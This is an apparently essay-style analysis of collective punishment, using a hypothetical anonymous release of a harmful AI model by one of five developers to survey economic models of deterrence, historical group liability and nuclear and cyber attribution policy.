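# Punishing Every Plausible Suspect to Deter an Unknown Culprit

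## Punishing a group because the culprit is unknown

Collective punishment means penalising every member of a group for an act that only some of them committed. Schools, armies, football authorities and governments all use it, often because the culprit is in the group but nobody outside it can tell who it is.

In a hypothetical case, someone anonymously puts a powerful AI model on the internet, free to download. Criminals use it to break into hospital networks and do $100 million of damage. Only five developers had the staff and computing power to build the model. All five deny releasing it, and the evidence fits each of them equally well. A regulator has to decide what to do about the five.

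The incident is invented, but developers do release models anonymously, mostly as product previews. In March 2026 an unnamed model appeared on a platform for software developers. Baptista (2026), in *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*, reported that it set off speculation about the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, until it emerged that the phone maker Xiaomi had built it. In August a model called Ox Alpha set off similar speculation. Users compared its error messages, output patterns and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units) with those of known models. Most guessed the Chinese company Zhipu, according to the technology site 极客公园, in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026). Two days later Сизов (2026), in *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha*, noted that some suspicion had moved to Microsoft. Both models ran through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on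 to the companies operating the models, so OpenRouter presumably knew who was behind them. The developer in the hypothetical case is harder to identify because it uploaded a file and left.

Working out who committed an act is called attribution, and it usually comes with some probability of error.

### The suspect set and the three choices

The five developers are the suspect set, the smallest group known to contain the culprit. This definition follows *Collective Responsibility* (Miceli 2013). The group should be the smallest because a regulator that fined every AI company on earth would certainly reach the culprit, but would also fine hundreds of firms it already knew to be innocent. It must also be known to contain the culprit because, if a sixth laboratory had quietly acquired the same abilities, fining the five might miss the culprit altogether. Miceli illustrates such a miss with the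 biblical story of Herod, who ordered the killing of every boy under two in the region and still failed to kill the one he was after.

Once the regulator cannot narrow the set of suspects any further, it can punish all of them, some of them or none. Dillbary and Miceli (2023) insist in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* that this is a choice, and that lawyers obscure it when they describe punishing innocent people as an error.

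Authorities often punish nobody when they cannot tell which suspect is guilty. In 1999, DNA evidence from a rape in Michigan pointed to a pair of identical twins. One of them had done it, but both denied it, and both were still free when Dillbary and Miceli wrote. States do the same. In the early 2000s, hackers took helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks in a series of intrusions known as Titan Rain. Experts suspected the Chinese government but could not rule out Chinese civilians acting alone, or another country trying to make China look responsible. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), the United States did not retaliate because of that doubt.

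Punishing everyone is not rare either. After clashes on a motorway in January 2026, Italy's interior ministry banned Roma and Fiorentina fans from travelling for the rest of the football season, a case that Schild, in *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few*, cites as typical. American prosecutors tried something similar after the protests of 20 January 2017 in Washington. Police arrested more than 200 people, including journalists and medics, and prosecutors sought to hold dozens of them criminally responsible for windows that a handful of people had smashed. Juries acquitted some defendants, judges declared mistrials for others, and by 2018 prosecutors had dropped every remaining charge, but the defendants had already suffered serious hardship. Dillbary and Miceli extend the idea to roadside checkpoints and mass searches, arguing that these also burden many people in order to reach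 a few.

The regulator can also punish some of the suspects rather than all or none, but then it needs a way to choose them. If it picks two of the five firms by lottery, it punishes the culprit with probability 2/5 and always punishes at least one innocent firm. If it picks four, the probability rises to 4/5, but it always punishes at least three innocent firms.

The other way is to go by likelihood, striking off the least likely suspects one after another. Dillbary and Miceli imagine a crowd of 200 from which someone breaks a shop window: by finding out who stood near the shop, police might cut the suspects to ten. Every such step costs money and may strike off the guilty person by mistake. Carried to its end, the process becomes individual punishment, which means investigating in order to single out one suspect and punishing only that one. (Writers on civil war draw a similar line between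 selective violence, aimed at people for what they individually did, and indiscriminate violence, aimed at them for where they live or whom they belong with.)

The evidence points equally to all five developers, so picking the most likely culprit would mean picking at random. Weak evidence may be worse than none. For example, a regulator that had acted on the popular guess in mid-March 2026 would have penalised DeepSeek for Xiaomi's model.

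### What deterrence requires

In the standard economic account of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker's work of 1968, a would-be offender compares the gain from the offence with the expected sanction, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of suffering it. The offence is worthwhile to the offender if the gain is larger.

Suppose that releasing the model anonymously was worth $40 million to the developer, perhaps because it undercut a rival's sales, and that the penalty is $100 million.

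- If investigators find the culprit nine times out of ten, the expected sanction is 0.9 × $100 million = $90 million, and the release does not pay.
- If the regulator draws one of the five names at random, it is 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million, and the release does pay.

The two lines have the same penalty and differ only in attribution. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) starts from this multiplication but goes on to show that it leaves out much of the problem. The regulator could compensate with a harsher penalty, but under the lottery the penalty would have to exceed $200 million, and a firm can't pay more than it has. The basic attraction of collective punishment is that fining all five firms makes the culprit pay with certainty, which returns the expected sanction to $100 million without any investigation.

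The calculation leaves out what happens to a developer that behaves well. In Becker's account, the authority punishes either the culprit or nobody. But an authority that always punishes someone from the suspect set will sometimes punish an innocent member, and one that punishes the whole set always will. Deterrence therefore depends on a developer's gain from abstaining, which is how much its expected sanction falls if it does not offend. If all five developers are fined, that gain depends on what the other four do. A developer saves the full $100 million by holding back if the others do too, but saves nothing if one of them is going to release a model anyway, because it will be fined regardless.

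Attribution can also fail in ways that have little to do with choosing among suspects. Baliga and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake and illustrate each with a computer attack. In misidentification, the defender blames the wrong party. In 1998 the Pentagon at first attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In detection failure, the defender misses an attack, as when Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts for the damage done by the Stuxnet worm. A false alarm is a signal that an offence occurred when none did. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI of an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, but the activity was a test by hackers hired by the party's Michigan branch.

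Fining all five developers solves misidentification only in the sense that the culprit cannot escape a fine because another firm was blamed. It does nothing about undetected offences, and it makes false alarms more expensive because each one results in fines for five innocent firms instead of one.

### Three practices that resemble it

People punish groups for several reasons, and only one of them requires an unknown culprit. Nakao and Chai (2011), in *Criminal conflict as collective punishment*, asked why a single crime across an ethnic or tribal border can lead to large-scale violence. Avengers may be unable to identify the culprit. They may know the culprit and think he will suffer more if they hurt people close to him. Or they may want to force his group to control its own members.

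Relatives are usually punished when the culprit is known. Traditional Irish law made a killer's tribe pay the fine if he fled, because he was known but out of reach. Israel has likewise demolished the family homes of Palestinians who carried out attacks. If such penalties work, they do so because the culprit cares about the people punished or because those people can hand him over. Neither reason applies to competing companies, and a guilty developer might welcome seeing four competitors fined along with it.

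Employers pay for wrongs that their staff commit at work, and again the culprit is often known. The law holds employers liable because they can supervise their workers and have more money than they do. Roman law had a harsher version, called noxal liability, in which the head of a household either paid for a wrong by his son or slave or handed the wrongdoer over. None of the five developers can hire, supervise or dismiss anyone at the other four.

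When governments sanction a state that shelters terrorists, they are responding to the state's own act of sheltering them. Miceli adds that the punishing side tends to regard the citizens as collaborators or sympathisers, which makes their suffering look less like that of innocents. A sector-wide sanction restricts trade or finance for all firms in an industry or country, regardless of what each firm did. It may be the same kind of sanction or a response to an unknown culprit, depending on whether the government imposing it knows which firm offended.

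Many of the historical precedents mix these practices, so an unsorted list of them proves little. Each precedent in later sections is therefore labeled by practice. The table sorts some of the best-known ones, most of them from Miceli's survey.

| Precedent | Did the authority know the culprit? | Who bore the burden | What kind of burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery under Hammurabi's code | No | The city where it happened | Compensation |
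| Robbery under old English law | No | Villagers who failed to identify the robber | Compensation |
| Killer in flight, traditional Irish law | Yes, but he was out of reach | His tribe | Fine paid in reparation |
| Roman noxal liability | Yes | Head of the household | Damages, or surrender of the wrongdoer |
| Roman decimation | All the soldiers shared some responsibility | One soldier in ten, by lot | Death |
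| *Ybarra v. Spangard*, California, 1944 | No, but the defendants presumably did | Several medical staff | Compensation |

The last row is the easiest to misread. A patient was injured during an operation and could not say who had caused the injury, and the court let him collect from several of the staff jointly. The staff had been in the room, and their silence was part of the reason for holding them all liable. Miceli compares that silence to harbouring the guilty party. An innocent AI developer differs because it may know only that it did not release the model.

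### Five positions, and where they part

Writers on the subject hold five main views about what an authority should do with a suspect set.

- Punishing everyone restores deterrence: Miceli and Segerson (2004), in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, name certain punishment of the offender and savings on detection as its advantages, and Dillbary and Miceli work out when it is optimal, while saying that they do not recommend it.
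- Shared punishment leads to mutual policing, in which members watch, restrain or report each other because all would share the penalty, a view that Dillbary and Miceli trace to Richard Posner, Hal Varian, Saul Levmore and Daryl Levinson.
- Punishing everyone removes the reason to stay innocent, an objection that rests on a finding by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell that mistaken convictions weaken deterrence.
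- Punishing the innocent is wrong even if it works, as retributivists hold, since in their view only the blameworthy deserve punishment, and the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids it in war.
- Suspects should share the victim's loss without anyone treating them as guilty, which is what courts do under market-share liability, a civil rule that makes each possible maker of a harmful product pay in proportion to its share of sales.

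Much of the disagreement is about whether a member of the group is still better off not committing the offence. Dillbary and Miceli acknowledge in a footnote that wrongful punishment could make lawful behaviour less attractive, but set the effect aside as "probably very remote for most people". That seems fair for one person in a large city, but it is much less convincing for one firm in a group of five, which has good reason to wonder what the other four are planning.

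A second disagreement is about what group members can see and do. Posner had in mind societies without separate rooms or doors, where everyone knew what everyone else was doing and could pressure a troublesome cousin. Companies, however, guard their plans from one another. Dillbary (2021) warns in *The Case Against Collective Liability* that even when members do know something, group liability can lead them to keep quiet, lie or conspire to lie. The mutual-policing view depends on whether AI developers could watch and stop each other, which is a factual question.

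The remaining disagreement is over whether the burden is a punishment or a shared cost, which differ in amount as well as stigma. A civil court cannot award more than the harm, so the five developers would owe $20 million each for the $100 million of damage. With a $100 million penalty, each developer pays the full amount, and the regulator collects $500 million. Overextraction means threatening suspects with more in total than the harm done, so that someone names the culprit or the culprit confesses. In Miceli's example, the harm is $500 and each suspect is threatened with a $600 penalty, so the culprit saves $100 by confessing and paying for the harm alone. The shared cost is far easier to defend to the four innocent firms, and it compensates the hospitals in full. But the guilty developer made $40 million from the release, so it still keeps $20 million after paying its share.

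## The case that punishing everyone restores deterrence

A fine on all five developers reaches the culprit without any investigation, so the culprit gains nothing by hiding the evidence. The argument is strongest when evidence is very hard to get, as with an anonymously uploaded file, because the regulator must otherwise guess who did it or let the culprit keep its profit.

But a regulator that can fine five firms without proof could also use that power in other ways, such as fining one firm much more heavily. Economists have compared these options and found less support for group punishment than one might expect.

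### One heavy fine or several lighter ones

Miceli and Segerson model a group of *n* people that contains exactly one offender. Under individual punishment, the authority fines one suspect, who is the real offender with probability *p*. Under group punishment, all *n* members pay the same fine. Each dollar that an innocent person pays counts as a loss to society of σ (sigma) dollars.

As in Becker's account, the potential offender weighs the gain against the expected fine, but the authority knows only how likely gains of different sizes are. The authority announces its strategy in advance and has to stick to it, because fines can't prevent an offence that has already happened.

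Suppose first that investigation is impossible. The authority can then only pick a suspect at random, so *p* = 1/*n*. The two strategies compare as follows for the five developers.

- If the regulator fines all five firms $100 million, the culprit pays $100 million and the four innocent firms pay $400 million between them.
- If it draws one firm by lot and fines it $500 million, the culprit expects to pay 1/5 × $500 million = $100 million, and the innocent firms together expect to pay 4/5 × $500 million = $400 million.

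Both strategies deter the same offences and take the same amount from innocent firms on average. In general, a fine of *nF* on one random suspect is equivalent to a fine of *F* on everyone. The culprit expects to pay (1/*n*) × *nF* = *F*, and the innocent members together expect to pay (1 − 1/*n*) × *nF* = (*n* − 1)*F*. So punishing the whole group has no advantage over a lottery, as long as the authority can make the single fine large enough.

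If the authority can also buy evidence, individual punishment can be better than group punishment. A lottery is individual punishment with an investigation budget of zero, so an authority that can choose its budget can always do at least as well. Suppose investigators would pick the right developer eight times in ten. A fine of $125 million on their suspect then gives the culprit the same expected fine of $100 million, but innocent firms expect to pay only 0.2 × $125 million = $25 million in total. The investigation is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected harm from the $375 million in wrongful fines it avoids. Miceli and Segerson conclude that group punishment is never better than individual punishment when the aim is deterrence.

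The equivalence between the lottery and the group fine also assumes that the culprit is indifferent to risk. The lottery's one-in-five chance of a $500 million loss would deter a cautious firm more than the group fine's certain loss of $100 million. The group fine would deter a risk-seeking firm more.

### Why fairness can favour the group

Miceli and Segerson find that, roughly speaking, individual punishment is better for deterrence and group punishment is fairer. Most people would probably expect the reverse, since group punishment penalises more people and individual punishment harms fewer innocent ones. The 
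finding depends partly on a narrow sense of "fairness", in which the culprit's penalty should be in proportion to the offence. The benefit to society therefore rises with the fine up to a fitting amount and falls beyond it. In this analysis, wrongful fines still count as a cost, but deterrence no longer matters because the offence has already happened.

An authority that wants a proportionate penalty cannot make up for a small chance of catching the culprit by raising the fine. If it picks one of five firms at random and fines it five times the fitting amount, the culprit pays nothing four times out of five and far too much the fifth time. A potential offender cares about the average of those outcomes, but neither outcome is proportionate.

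The comparison is easy to calculate in a simpler version of the model, in which Miceli fixes the size of the penalty. Suppose society gains 100 units from punishing the guilty developer and loses 10 for each innocent one it punishes.

| Strategy | Calculation | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Punish all five | 100 − 4 × 10 | 60 |
| Punish one at random | 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 | 12 |
| Investigate at a cost of 5, right half the time | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 − 5 | 40 |
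| Investigate at a cost of 5, right nine times in ten | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 − 5 | 84 |

The lottery yields exactly a fifth of the net benefit of punishing everyone, so if punishing one random suspect is worthwhile, punishing all of them is too. Investigation does better than group punishment here once investigators are right about 68% of the time. The result depends just as much on the weight given to innocent suffering. If that weight is zero, group punishment is always best, because it catches the culprit without the cost of investigating. If it is 25 units per innocent firm, punishing all five has no net benefit.

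Miceli and Segerson think this explains why group punishment was more common in ancient societies, which had no specialised police and saw punishment as revenge. That is plausible, though they support it with a handful of examples, several from the Bible.

In Miceli's simpler model, the 100 units can represent deterrence as well as retribution, so punishing the group can be better for deterrence. The earlier model found that it never is, because there the authority can raise the fine when it punishes only one suspect, while the simpler model imposes the same penalty under both strategies. Whether deterrence can justify punishing the group therefore depends on how high the fine can go.

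### Choosing how many to punish

Dillbary and Miceli, in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, take up that question by letting the authority choose how many suspects to punish, how large the penalty is, and how much effort to put into investigation. They published the formal version in *Reformulating Detection in the Economic Model of Crime* (2025). Their main example is again the crowd of 200. One protester has done $500 of damage, and the police want the culprit to expect a fine equal to the harm. At first, they assume that fines cost nothing to impose and that fining innocent people is no loss to society.

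Any combination then works as long as the number of people fined, multiplied by the fine, comes to 200 × $500 = $100,000.

| Protesters fined | Fine for each | Culprit's chance of paying | Culprit's expected fine | Paid by innocent protesters, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | $500 | Certain | $500 | $99,500 |
| 50, by lot | $2,000 | 1 in 4 | $500 | $99,500 |
| 1, by lot | $100,000 | 1 in 200 | $500 | $99,500 |

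(The article gives the chance in the middle row as 1 in 50, but that would make the expected fine only $40.)

Under these assumptions, the police should never spend anything on finding the culprit. Miceli and Segerson recommend investigation because they count wrongful fines as a loss. Dillbary and Miceli's first calculation does not, even though the last column shows that innocent protesters pay $99,500 on average for $500 of damage.

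They admit that the result looks arbitrary, but call it "merely a quantitative extension" of Gary Becker's earlier proposal. Becker wanted to save on policing by catching fewer offenders and punishing those few beyond the harm they had done. The comparison isn't convincing, because in Becker's scheme the extra money comes from offenders, while here nearly all of it comes from innocent people.

A stronger argument for punishing a group is that few protesters have $100,000. If each can pay at most $2,000, the police have to fine at least 50 people to keep the culprit's expected fine at $500. If each can pay at most $1,000, they have to fine 100. If the limit is $400, the culprit's expected fine is only $400 even when the police fine the whole crowd, and detective work can't raise it because the culprit is already certain to pay the maximum. The limit is what the poorest suspect can pay, since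 everyone pays the same fine.

The same problem arises if none of the five developers can pay more than $150 million. To reach an expected fine of $100 million, the regulator then has to fine at least four of them, at $125 million each if it fines exactly four. Fining only one would work only if investigators could pick the right firm at least two times in three. If they can't, and if wrongful fines do little harm, group punishment deters better than any form of individual punishment.

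### When punishment is expensive

Prison costs money, which makes large groups less attractive. In Dillbary and Miceli's example, a day in jail costs a protester $500 and the state $100. Jailing all 200 protesters for a day therefore costs society $120,000. Suppose instead that an investigation narrows the crowd to 50 suspects, with an even chance that the culprit is among them. Jailing those 50 costs $30,000, and the culprit's expected penalty is 0.5 × $500 = $250. (Dillbary and Miceli apply the 50% chance to every protester, but only the culprit faces it. For the average protester, the chance is 50 in 200, or 25%.)

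The police can do better by jailing only the 25 most likely suspects, for two days each. The total cost stays at $30,000, because half as many people serve twice as long. The culprit's expected penalty stays at $250 if the smaller group has a 25% chance of including him. The actual chance is higher, because the police dropped the least likely suspects. They can therefore cut spending on investigation until the chance falls to 25%, which saves money without weakening deterrence.

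They can repeat this step until only one suspect remains or the sentence reaches its legal maximum. The same reasoning applies to fines once society counts wrongful fines as a loss. Group punishment then makes sense only if the maximum penalty for a single suspect is too low to deter. Some offences may not be worth punishing at all, because they do less harm than punishing them would.

The burden of punishing a group does not always rise in proportion to its size, however. A Roman commander who executed an entire unit would have lost too many soldiers, and Miceli suggests that this is why the Romans killed one in ten by lot. The Italian army did something similar in the First World War to units that fled. But Miceli and Segerson point out that warfare may take fewer resources per person as the target grows, which would favour punishing whole groups.

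### Proposals in security policy

Governments have considered similar threats, including military ones, against other states. Levi (2008) explains in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* that a terrorist bomb in a shipping container is harder to trace to its sender than a missile, and that terrorists are hard to retaliate against. Some strategists have therefore proposed threatening the states from which terrorists might get a bomb or the material to make one.

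*Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) argues for a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would retaliate against a state whose badly guarded material ended up in a terrorist bomb. A Belfer Center paper (2011) proposes punishing only states that knowingly let terrorists acquire weapons or material, with consequences ranging from financial reparations to military retaliation. A milder Belfer Center proposal would make every country, including the United States, pay damages for harm done with its stray material.

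All three proposals assume that investigators can trace the material to one state, so they resemble an employer's liability for its staff more than a penalty on every suspect. Tracing the material may be difficult, since 80% of seizures of nuclear material match no recorded theft, according to International Atomic Energy Agency figures cited by the Belfer Center. If investigators could not trace it, a group penalty would fall on every state that could have been the source. Litwak (2016), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, counted nine states with nuclear weapons and 26 with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks. The nine include Britain, France and the United States, so the United States would have to threaten two allies and itself.

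Official American policy has been vaguer. In October 2006, President George W. Bush said that the United States would hold North Korea "accountable" if it passed nuclear weapons or material to terrorists. In February 2008 his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, extended the threat to any state that supported or enabled terrorists' efforts to get such weapons. Levi notes that this wording seemed to cover accidental losses too. Litwak calls the phrase "fully accountable" deliberately ambiguous: it does not commit the United States to retaliate, but fear of retaliation might persuade governments to guard their stocks better.

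Levi thinks threatening careless states would do more harm than good. Russia and Pakistan already have a strong reason to guard their stocks, since terrorists might use a stolen bomb on Moscow or Islamabad. An American threat to attack Russia militarily would not be believable. The threat of punishment would also give a government that discovered a theft a reason to hide it, because reporting it would identify that government as the source of any later explosion. Governments would also become less willing to share the data on their nuclear material that investigators need to trace a bomb.

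His objection also exposes a weakness in the economic models, which assume that the penalty does not affect how much the authority must spend to get evidence. In Levi's case the suspects hold much of the evidence, and threatening them makes it harder to get. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it relied on developers to report stolen models.

Levi makes an exception for North Korea, whose leaders he thinks might deliberately sell a weapon. He recommends threatening to retaliate on strong but imperfect evidence, whether or not the leadership approved the transfer. This lowers the standard of proof for one suspect without threatening the others. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) is more cautious about threats that rely on tracing the material. It supports improving attribution, at least for responding to an attack, but describes the prospects for deterrence as uncertain.

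Computer attacks raise the same difficulty more often. Baliga and colleagues list a 2010 book by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake among the works that call for more aggressive retaliation across the board. One possible rule would hold each government responsible for any attack launched from its territory, so that the victim would not need to know who carried it out. But attackers can choose which territory an attack appears to come from. The 1998 intrusions that the Pentagon first blamed on Iraq came through Abu Dhabi, and the United States even sent a strike team there. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. A territorial rule would have penalised the United Arab Emirates and North Korea for these attacks and missed the people behind them, whereas punishing every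 suspect at least reaches the culprit.

Baliga and colleagues' model, which allows for several potential attackers, counts against blanket retaliation because it implies that a state may deter better by committing to retaliate less after attacks that are especially hard to attribute.

The American nuclear war plan of the early 1960s targeted China whoever began the war, but it is a poor precedent for punishing every suspect. The planners included China because they treated the communist powers as a single enemy, not because they expected to be unsure who had attacked. China would have suffered for what an ally did, much like relatives punished for a known killer's crime. The plan was also secret, which limited how much it could deter anyone.

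### The assumption of a single potential offender

Miceli and Segerson assume that only one member of the group could gain from the offence, and that this offender "hides out" among the others. They contrast this with economic work on pollution and on teams of workers, in which every member might offend.

This assumption makes the threat of group punishment very effective. If the only potential offender abstains, no offence occurs and nobody is fined, so abstaining saves that person the whole fine.

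Dillbary and Miceli say that their model can easily cover several culprits. Doing so changes how many guilty people the police are looking for, but it doesn't explain how each of them decides whether to offend. Dillbary and Miceli also set aside how wrongful punishment affects the value of obeying the law. That effect matters in exactly this case, because a person can be fined for someone else's offence.

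## The case that shared punishment makes members police each other

Someone who can be fined for a neighbour's offence has a reason to stop the neighbour. The models discussed so far leave out this incentive, because their innocent suspects do nothing except bear the punishment. Many defenders of group penalties regard it as the main benefit.

### Members as monitors

The law professor Daryl Levinson made the general case in *Collective Sanctions* (2003). He argued that an authority may punish group members, even if it doesn't believe they share the blame, because they are better placed than the authority to identify, watch and control the wrongdoer, and the threat gives them a reason to do so. Richard Posner had earlier written that collective liability in ancient societies "serves to enlist the entire population as informers and policemen", as Dillbary and Miceli report. Posner also thought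 it gave people a reason to restrain relatives who were likely to offend but too poor to pay.

The argument works only if members know more than the authority and can restrain each other more cheaply. Suppose a town would have to spend 50 a year on guards to stop a quarrelsome man from fighting, while his brother could do it for 5. If the town fines the brother 10 for any year in which the man fights, the brother will spend the 5 to avoid the fine, and the town will save 50.

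The best-known modern example is lending to the poor. Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, studied the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which let villagers form small groups whose members guaranteed each other's loans. Villagers could tell which of their neighbours were creditworthy when the bank could not. Stiglitz, in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, attributed Grameen's financial success mainly to peer monitoring. He may have overstated its role, since Karlan and Giné (2008) found no increase in default three years after a Philippine bank removed group liability from randomly chosen groups.

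Grameen's borrowers also chose their partners, so they could turn away risky borrowers. The five AI developers can't do that. How well members know each other also matters. *Group Lending with Adverse Selection* (Laffont and N'Guessan, 1999) presents a model in which group loans are efficient if the borrowers know each other, but joint liability does nothing for the bank if they don't.

### Stopping the offence and naming the culprit

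Members can help an authority by preventing an offence or by naming the culprit afterwards. They can prevent it only if they know about it in advance and have some way to interfere, but they can name the culprit as long as they know who did it and are willing to talk. A nurse may see which surgeon made a mistake but not have time to stop it. A father may be able to keep his own son at home at night without knowing whose son burned down a barn.

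It is hard to design one penalty that encourages members both to prevent an offence and to name the culprit afterwards. An authority that wants a name should spare everyone else once it has one, because otherwise they gain nothing by talking. But this makes prevention less attractive. Suppose each member faces a fine of 60, preventing the offence costs 40, and naming the culprit costs 30. If naming the culprit cancels the fine for the others, it is cheaper for a member to let the offence happen and then talk. If the authority fines the group regardless, members will pay for prevention but keep quiet when it fails.

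The English Riot Act of 1714 took the second approach. Owners of damaged property could recover their losses from the inhabitants of the district even if the authorities had caught and punished the rioter. The first approach can still prevent some offences indirectly, because a potential culprit who expects the neighbours to report him may decide not to offend.

### Threatening more than the harm

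Levmore's *Gomorrah to Ybarra and More* (1995) considers overextraction as a way to get people to reveal what they know. The five developers, whose hospital victims lost $100 million, illustrate its effect. Suppose a developer that names the culprit will suffer $30 million in reprisals, perhaps from lawsuits and lost contracts.

| Threatened penalty per firm | Total threatened | Cost of silence to a firm that knows | Cost of informing |
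|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $100 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| $60 million | $300 million | $60 million | $30 million |

If the regulator only divides up the loss, nobody informs. But if it charges each firm $60 million, informing saves a firm $30 million. The regulator can also offer to charge the culprit only $50 million if it confesses, $10 million less than it would pay by keeping quiet. This offer can work even if the other four firms know nothing, because the culprit always knows what it did.

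The discount has two drawbacks. The hospitals get back only half of their loss, and a firm that expected to gain more than $50 million from releasing the model could release it, confess and keep the difference. The developer in the hypothetical case gained $40 million, so it would still lose money. To get both a confession and the full $100 million, the regulator would have to threaten each firm with a penalty of more than $100 million.

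Another obstacle to informing is that when several firms know who did it, each would rather let another firm speak up and suffer the reprisals. If the four innocent firms all know, cannot coordinate and reason alike, each has about a 21% chance of informing, because at that probability informing and waiting both cost a firm $30 million on average. The chance that all four keep quiet is then about 40%.

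According to Miceli, Levmore recognized that the threat may not be believable. The culprit may expect the public to object to such heavy penalties on innocent people. In the example, a witness would inform only if it thought the regulator was more than 50% likely to carry out the threat, and the culprit would confess only if it thought this was more than about 83% likely. If nobody talks, the regulator must either back down or take $240 million from four innocent firms.

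### A murdered master's slaves

In AD 61 a slave killed Pedanius Secundus, the city prefect of Rome, in his own house. Custom required the execution of every slave who lived under the same roof, and Pedanius had four hundred.

The historian Tacitus writes that the slave killed Pedanius either because Pedanius refused to free him after agreeing on a price, or because the two men were rivals for a lover. The Romans therefore seem to have known who the killer was. They punished the other slaves for failing to protect their master, not because they couldn't tell who was guilty.

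A crowd gathered to defend the slaves, and some senators objected to killing so many people, including women and children, when most were clearly innocent. The jurist Gaius Cassius Longinus defended the custom. He asked how the killer could have got a weapon, passed the guards and carried a light into the bedroom without anyone noticing. He argued that masters lived among large numbers of slaves and that only the slaves' fear kept the masters safe. He admitted that innocent people would die but thought the public benefit justified it. The Senate agreed. When a crowd with stones and torches tried to stop the executions, the emperor Nero lined the route with soldiers.

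Cassius may have been right about the slaves near the bedroom, who could have heard something or raised the alarm. Most of the four hundred could not have done either, yet all of them faced the same penalty. The custom had not saved Pedanius, though we can't tell from one murder how many others it prevented.

### Tithings and the hue and cry

Medieval England had few prisons and almost no police. Under a system called frankpledge, the authorities sorted people into groups called tithings and fined the group when a member committed a crime. Many tithings had about ten members, but some had hundreds or covered a whole locality. By some accounts, each member paid a deposit and lost it if the tithing failed to hand over the offender.

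Dillbary and Miceli describe how the system relied on one or two wealthier members, known as chief pledges, who had to pay when the others could not. The chief pledges had the most to lose and often had the influence to find the culprit. Some paid their lord to remove a troublesome man from the tithing, which suggests they were trying to prevent offences as well as solve them.

The old English rule that made villagers pay for unsolved robberies also required them to raise the alarm and chase the robber. Miceli quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who described this as a duty to "make hue and cry after the felon".

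Ten neighbours could easily notice who had left the village and start a chase while the trail was fresh. A tithing of several hundred people knew less about each member. It is also unclear how often the culprit was unknown. Dillbary and Miceli describe tithings paying for crimes by an unidentified member, but they also cite Levmore's account of members losing deposits when one of them escaped arrest. In that case, the authorities presumably knew whom they were looking for. Frankpledge was therefore used to deal with both unknown culprits and known ones who had to be caught.

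Setting the amounts was a constant difficulty. Many members were poor, so deposits had to be small and could deter only minor crimes. In the twelfth century, a tithing usually paid half a mark when an offender escaped, which was such a burden that sheriffs sometimes waited a year or more to collect it. By 1285 half a mark was worth much less, and it no longer persuaded people to hunt down a neighbour they often sympathised with.

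Edward I made all the inhabitants of a hundred, a subdivision of a county, liable for robberies if they failed to produce the robbers. But so many people shared the liability that each had little reason to act. The Riot Act also made the hundred liable, and by 1936 at least 24 American states had laws that let victims of riots recover from cities or counties. An ordinary taxpayer in a large city has almost no control over rioters, so these laws work more like insurance than mutual policing.

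### Merchants liable for each other's debts

Merchants in medieval Europe lent money to strangers from distant towns, even though no impartial court had power over both sides. The economic historian Avner Greif, in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, attributes this partly to collective liability. If a merchant from Pisa failed to repay a Florentine, Florence could demand the money from Pisa and, if Pisa refused, seize the goods of any Pisan in its territory. In 1238, for example, a woman named Beatrice asked the Florentine court to retaliate against Pisa over money she said a Pisan's heirs owed her. The court agreed after Pisa refused to pay.

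In Greif's model, the debtor's home court pays a valid claim if future trade and the seized goods are worth more to its merchants than the cost of the dispute. The court then recovers the money from the debtor. For example, the debtor might owe 100 plus 10 in interest, while the lender spends 2 on complaining and each court spends 3 on checking the complaint.

1. The lender's court demands 100 + 10 + 2 + 3 = 115.
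2. The debtor's court pays the 115 and fines the debtor 118, which also covers its own costs.
3. The debtor ends up at least 8 worse off than if he had simply repaid the 110.

The lender knew who owed the money, so the culprit was out of reach rather than unknown. The system worked because merchants from the same town could watch and punish each other. They knew each other by name, travelled and lodged together, and witnessed each other's contracts. Their towns could seize a defaulter's property or expel him. The charters of Pontefract, Leeds and Great Yarmouth required a defaulter to compensate any fellow townsman whose goods had been seized because of him, so an innocent merchant, unlike the slaves in Rome, could recover his loss.

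Expanding trade weakened the system. As towns grew, it became harder to tell who belonged to them. At the fair of St Ives in 1275, merchants from Leicester denied that a debtor named Thomas Coventry was one of them. Coventry then turned up, admitted that he was from Leicester and sued the original plaintiffs for a false accusation. Wealthy merchants also turned against the system, because they could borrow on their own reputations and kept goods abroad that a foreign court might seize for someone else's debt.

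England abolished collective liability for debts in 1275, and in 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and many other Italian cities agreed to do the same. But according to a 1283 English statute, lenders had become poorer because they no longer had a quick way to recover debts. The practice also continued: 55 of the London mayor's 159 surviving letters on economic matters from 1360 to 1370 still reflect it. Greif's evidence shows that towns used and valued the system, but not how much it reduced default.

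### Why larger and richer groups watch less

*The Rise and Fall of Communal Liability in Ancient Law* (Parisi and Dari Mattiacci, 2003) offers a more general explanation for the decline of collective liability. In its model, a clan owns its wealth in common and pays for its members' crimes out of that wealth. In a clan of *N* members, each bears only 1/*N* of the cost of his own crime and gets only 1/*N* of the benefit of guarding against crimes by others.

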